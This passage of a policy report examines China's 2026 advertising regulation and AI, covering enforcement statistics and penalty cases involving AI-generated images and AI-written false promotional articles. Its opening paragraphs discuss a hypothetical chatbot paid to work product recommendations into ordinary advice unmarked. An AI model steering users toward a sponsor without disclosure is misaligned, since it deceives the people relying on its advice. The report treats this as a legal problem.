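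Suppose the skin-care company pays a chatbot's operator to recommend its moisturiser to people who ask about dry skin. Article 14 of the Advertising Law requires that viewers be able to recognise an advertisement as one. They can do so easily if the recommendation appears in a marked box below the answer, but it is harder if payment only makes the chatbot more likely to mention the product in an ordinary paragraph, where nothing visible separates the advertisement from the advice.

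The operator would have trouble claiming to be only a host, since its software writes and delivers the recommendation. It would probably be both agent and publisher, and face the heavier fines for those roles. Personal data is also a difficulty, because people tell chatbots things they would not type into a shopping site. A mention of eczema is again medical information that requires separate consent. The regulator wants such advertising to develop in compliance with the law but does not explain in the plan how an operator should do this.

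### What the industry statistics leave out

SAMR replaced its statistical forms for the advertising industry in July 2026. The new forms, in 市场监管总局's *广告业统计调查制度* (2026), are valid until July 2029. They divide revenue by type of service and by medium but have no question about AI.

The two closest items are the number of advertising staff who work in information technology and the company's spending on research and development. Companies above the size threshold report both, but smaller companies in the survey do not have to. The research figure covers the whole company, so a platform would include its spending on games or maps. The staff figure is limited to advertising but would miss a studio that rents an AI tool and employs no programmers.

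Officials will therefore find it hard to judge whether the AI measures in the Opinions worked. AI could even make the industry look smaller. If a studio used to charge 20,000 yuan for a video and now charges 2,000, reported production revenue falls even though the client gets the same advertisement.

### Advertising cases in 2026

Regulators published three running totals for 2026. The penalties include confiscated income as well as fines.

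| Period | Cases | Penalties | Average per case | Cases per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | About 15,000 | 69.3 million yuan | About 4,600 yuan | About 3,000 |
| January to June | 20,302 | 105 million yuan | About 5,200 yuan | About 3,400 |
| January to September | 33,754 | 165 million yuan | About 4,900 yuan | About 3,750 |

The total for January to May is the least reliable. Gu Baozhong of SAMR announced it at the June press conference, according to the Beijing News, and 每日经济新闻's *前5个月全国市场监管系统查处广告违法案件1.5万件* (2026) describes it as incomplete. Subtracting it from the half-year total would give about 5,300 cases for June alone, and penalties more than half as large as those of the previous five months combined. Cases from earlier months that were reported late probably explain part of that jump.

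Comparing the first half with the third quarter is safer. 中国网's *市场监管总局公布十起民生领域违法广告典型案例* (2026), a reprint of an SAMR announcement, gives the half-year total, and 市说新语's *市场监管总局公布7起涉导向违法广告典型案例* (2026), a post on SAMR's official WeChat account, gives the nine-month total. The difference is 13,452 cases for July to September, or almost 4,500 a month, about a third more than the monthly average in the first half. The average penalty fell from about 5,200 yuan to 4,500.

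This increase should not be credited to the Opinions, because several campaigns that began in March and April were already under way, SAMR added one on outdoor advertising, and inspectors had opened some of the summer's cases months earlier. A case count also measures inspectors' activity rather than the amount of deception. SAMR's national monitoring centre checked more than 200 million online advertisements in 2025, and the agency reported that the share of illegal ones was falling.

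None of the totals counts AI cases separately, and neither do the figures for the Yangtze delta (Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui). 央视新闻's *涉巧克力广告宣扬错误婚恋观等 12起违法广告典型案例公布* (2026), published on 12 November, reports that regulators there had handled 10,463 cases so far in 2026 and imposed 57.7 million yuan in penalties. The average penalty of about 5,500 yuan a case is slightly higher than the national average.

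The results of the April campaign, which was due to end in October, are equally hard to identify in these numbers, because the nine-month total covers most of the campaign but combines it with all other advertising work. SAMR also reported in October that major platforms, under its guidance, had blocked or removed 175,000 pieces of material. That figure concerns only the orientation of advertisements, and SAMR did not say how much of the material was AI-generated.

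### AI cases decided from June 2026

Regulators published three lists of typical cases between July and November, covering 28 different cases in all. They described AI as playing a part in two of them.

The first case concerned a bar in Quzhou, Zhejiang province, that used AI to make a picture for a "uniform party" on International Nurses' Day. The picture showed a woman in a cropped nurse's uniform, a miniskirt and black stockings, and the text combined a tribute to nurses with a promise to cure loneliness. In June 2026 the regulator in Kecheng district fined the bar 300,000 yuan because the advertisement violated good social customs, which Article 9 of the Advertising Law forbids. Nurses' Day falls on 12 May, so the offence came before the Opinions.

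The bar's offence was the ad's message, and a photograph of a hired model would have broken the same rule. Other fines on SAMR's October list support this reading. Regulators fined a seller of disinfectant 800,000 yuan for a video that demeaned women and a seller of tooth strips 500,000 yuan for a joke about kissing eight men, and SAMR did not mention AI in either case. The bar's fine was the fourth highest of seven and closer to the legal minimum of 200,000 yuan than to the maximum of one million, so the use of AI does not appear to have made the punishment harsher.

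The local newspaper 衢州日报 nevertheless treated the case as a lesson about the technology. Its commentary *AI广告岂能随意“擦边”* (2026) warned businesses that AI can free the imagination but that suggestive content has no place in brand promotion. This is reasonable practical advice, because an image tool makes it easy for a bar with no advertising staff to publish something an agency might have refused to make.

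The second case fits the concerns behind measure 16 much better. From June to September 2026, a Shanghai company that buys used gold and jewellery used AI tools to write promotional articles, which it edited and published on news sites. The articles claimed long-term partnerships with the Shanghai Gold Exchange and bank vaults, twenty years in the trade, more than 100,000 transactions without a dispute, and a quality certificate. None of this was true. 央视新闻 does not report whether the company asked for these claims or the software invented them, but the company was liable either way. The regulator in Jinshan district fined it 3,408 yuan in November. 央视新闻 mentions no penalty for the websites or the suppliers of the AI tools, and missing labels were not among the reported grounds for action in this case or the bar's.

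The lists probably understate the role of AI, because an inspector has to prove that a claim is false or a picture improper, not how someone made it. For example, SAMR's July list includes a company that advertised slimming capsules with a fictitious medical student, invented laboratory scenes and made-up results. The regulator in Shanghai's Yangpu district imposed 383,700 yuan in penalties in March. SAMR's summary does not specify whether the company used actors, AI or both.

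Regulators also punished the other two kinds of advertising named in measure 16. In June, inspectors in Nanjing fined a restaurant company 10,000 yuan for calling itself China's leading brand of fresh-beef hotpot, a category with no official statistics. In July, a regulator in Suqian fined a liquor seller 280,000 yuan because its livestream hosts had invented a well-connected father to make ordinary spirits seem exclusive.

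In the two AI cases, the bar paid a fine 88 times as large as the jewellery company's for an arguably less harmful advertisement. The bar faced a fixed minimum fine, whereas the jewellery company's fine probably depended on its advertising fee. If Jinshan's regulator applied the usual multiples, 3,408 yuan would be three times a fee of 1,136 yuan or four times a fee of 852 yuan. Either fee is plausible for articles that software wrote in minutes.

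The fine is far below the 200,000-yuan minimum for false advertisements with a very low fee, so Jinshan's regulator either did not consider the fee that low, reduced the penalty or used another article. As AI makes advertisements cheaper, inspectors will more often have to choose between fining a multiple of a tiny fee, which deters nobody, and applying the minimum to a small shop, which they can avoid only if they find grounds to reduce it.
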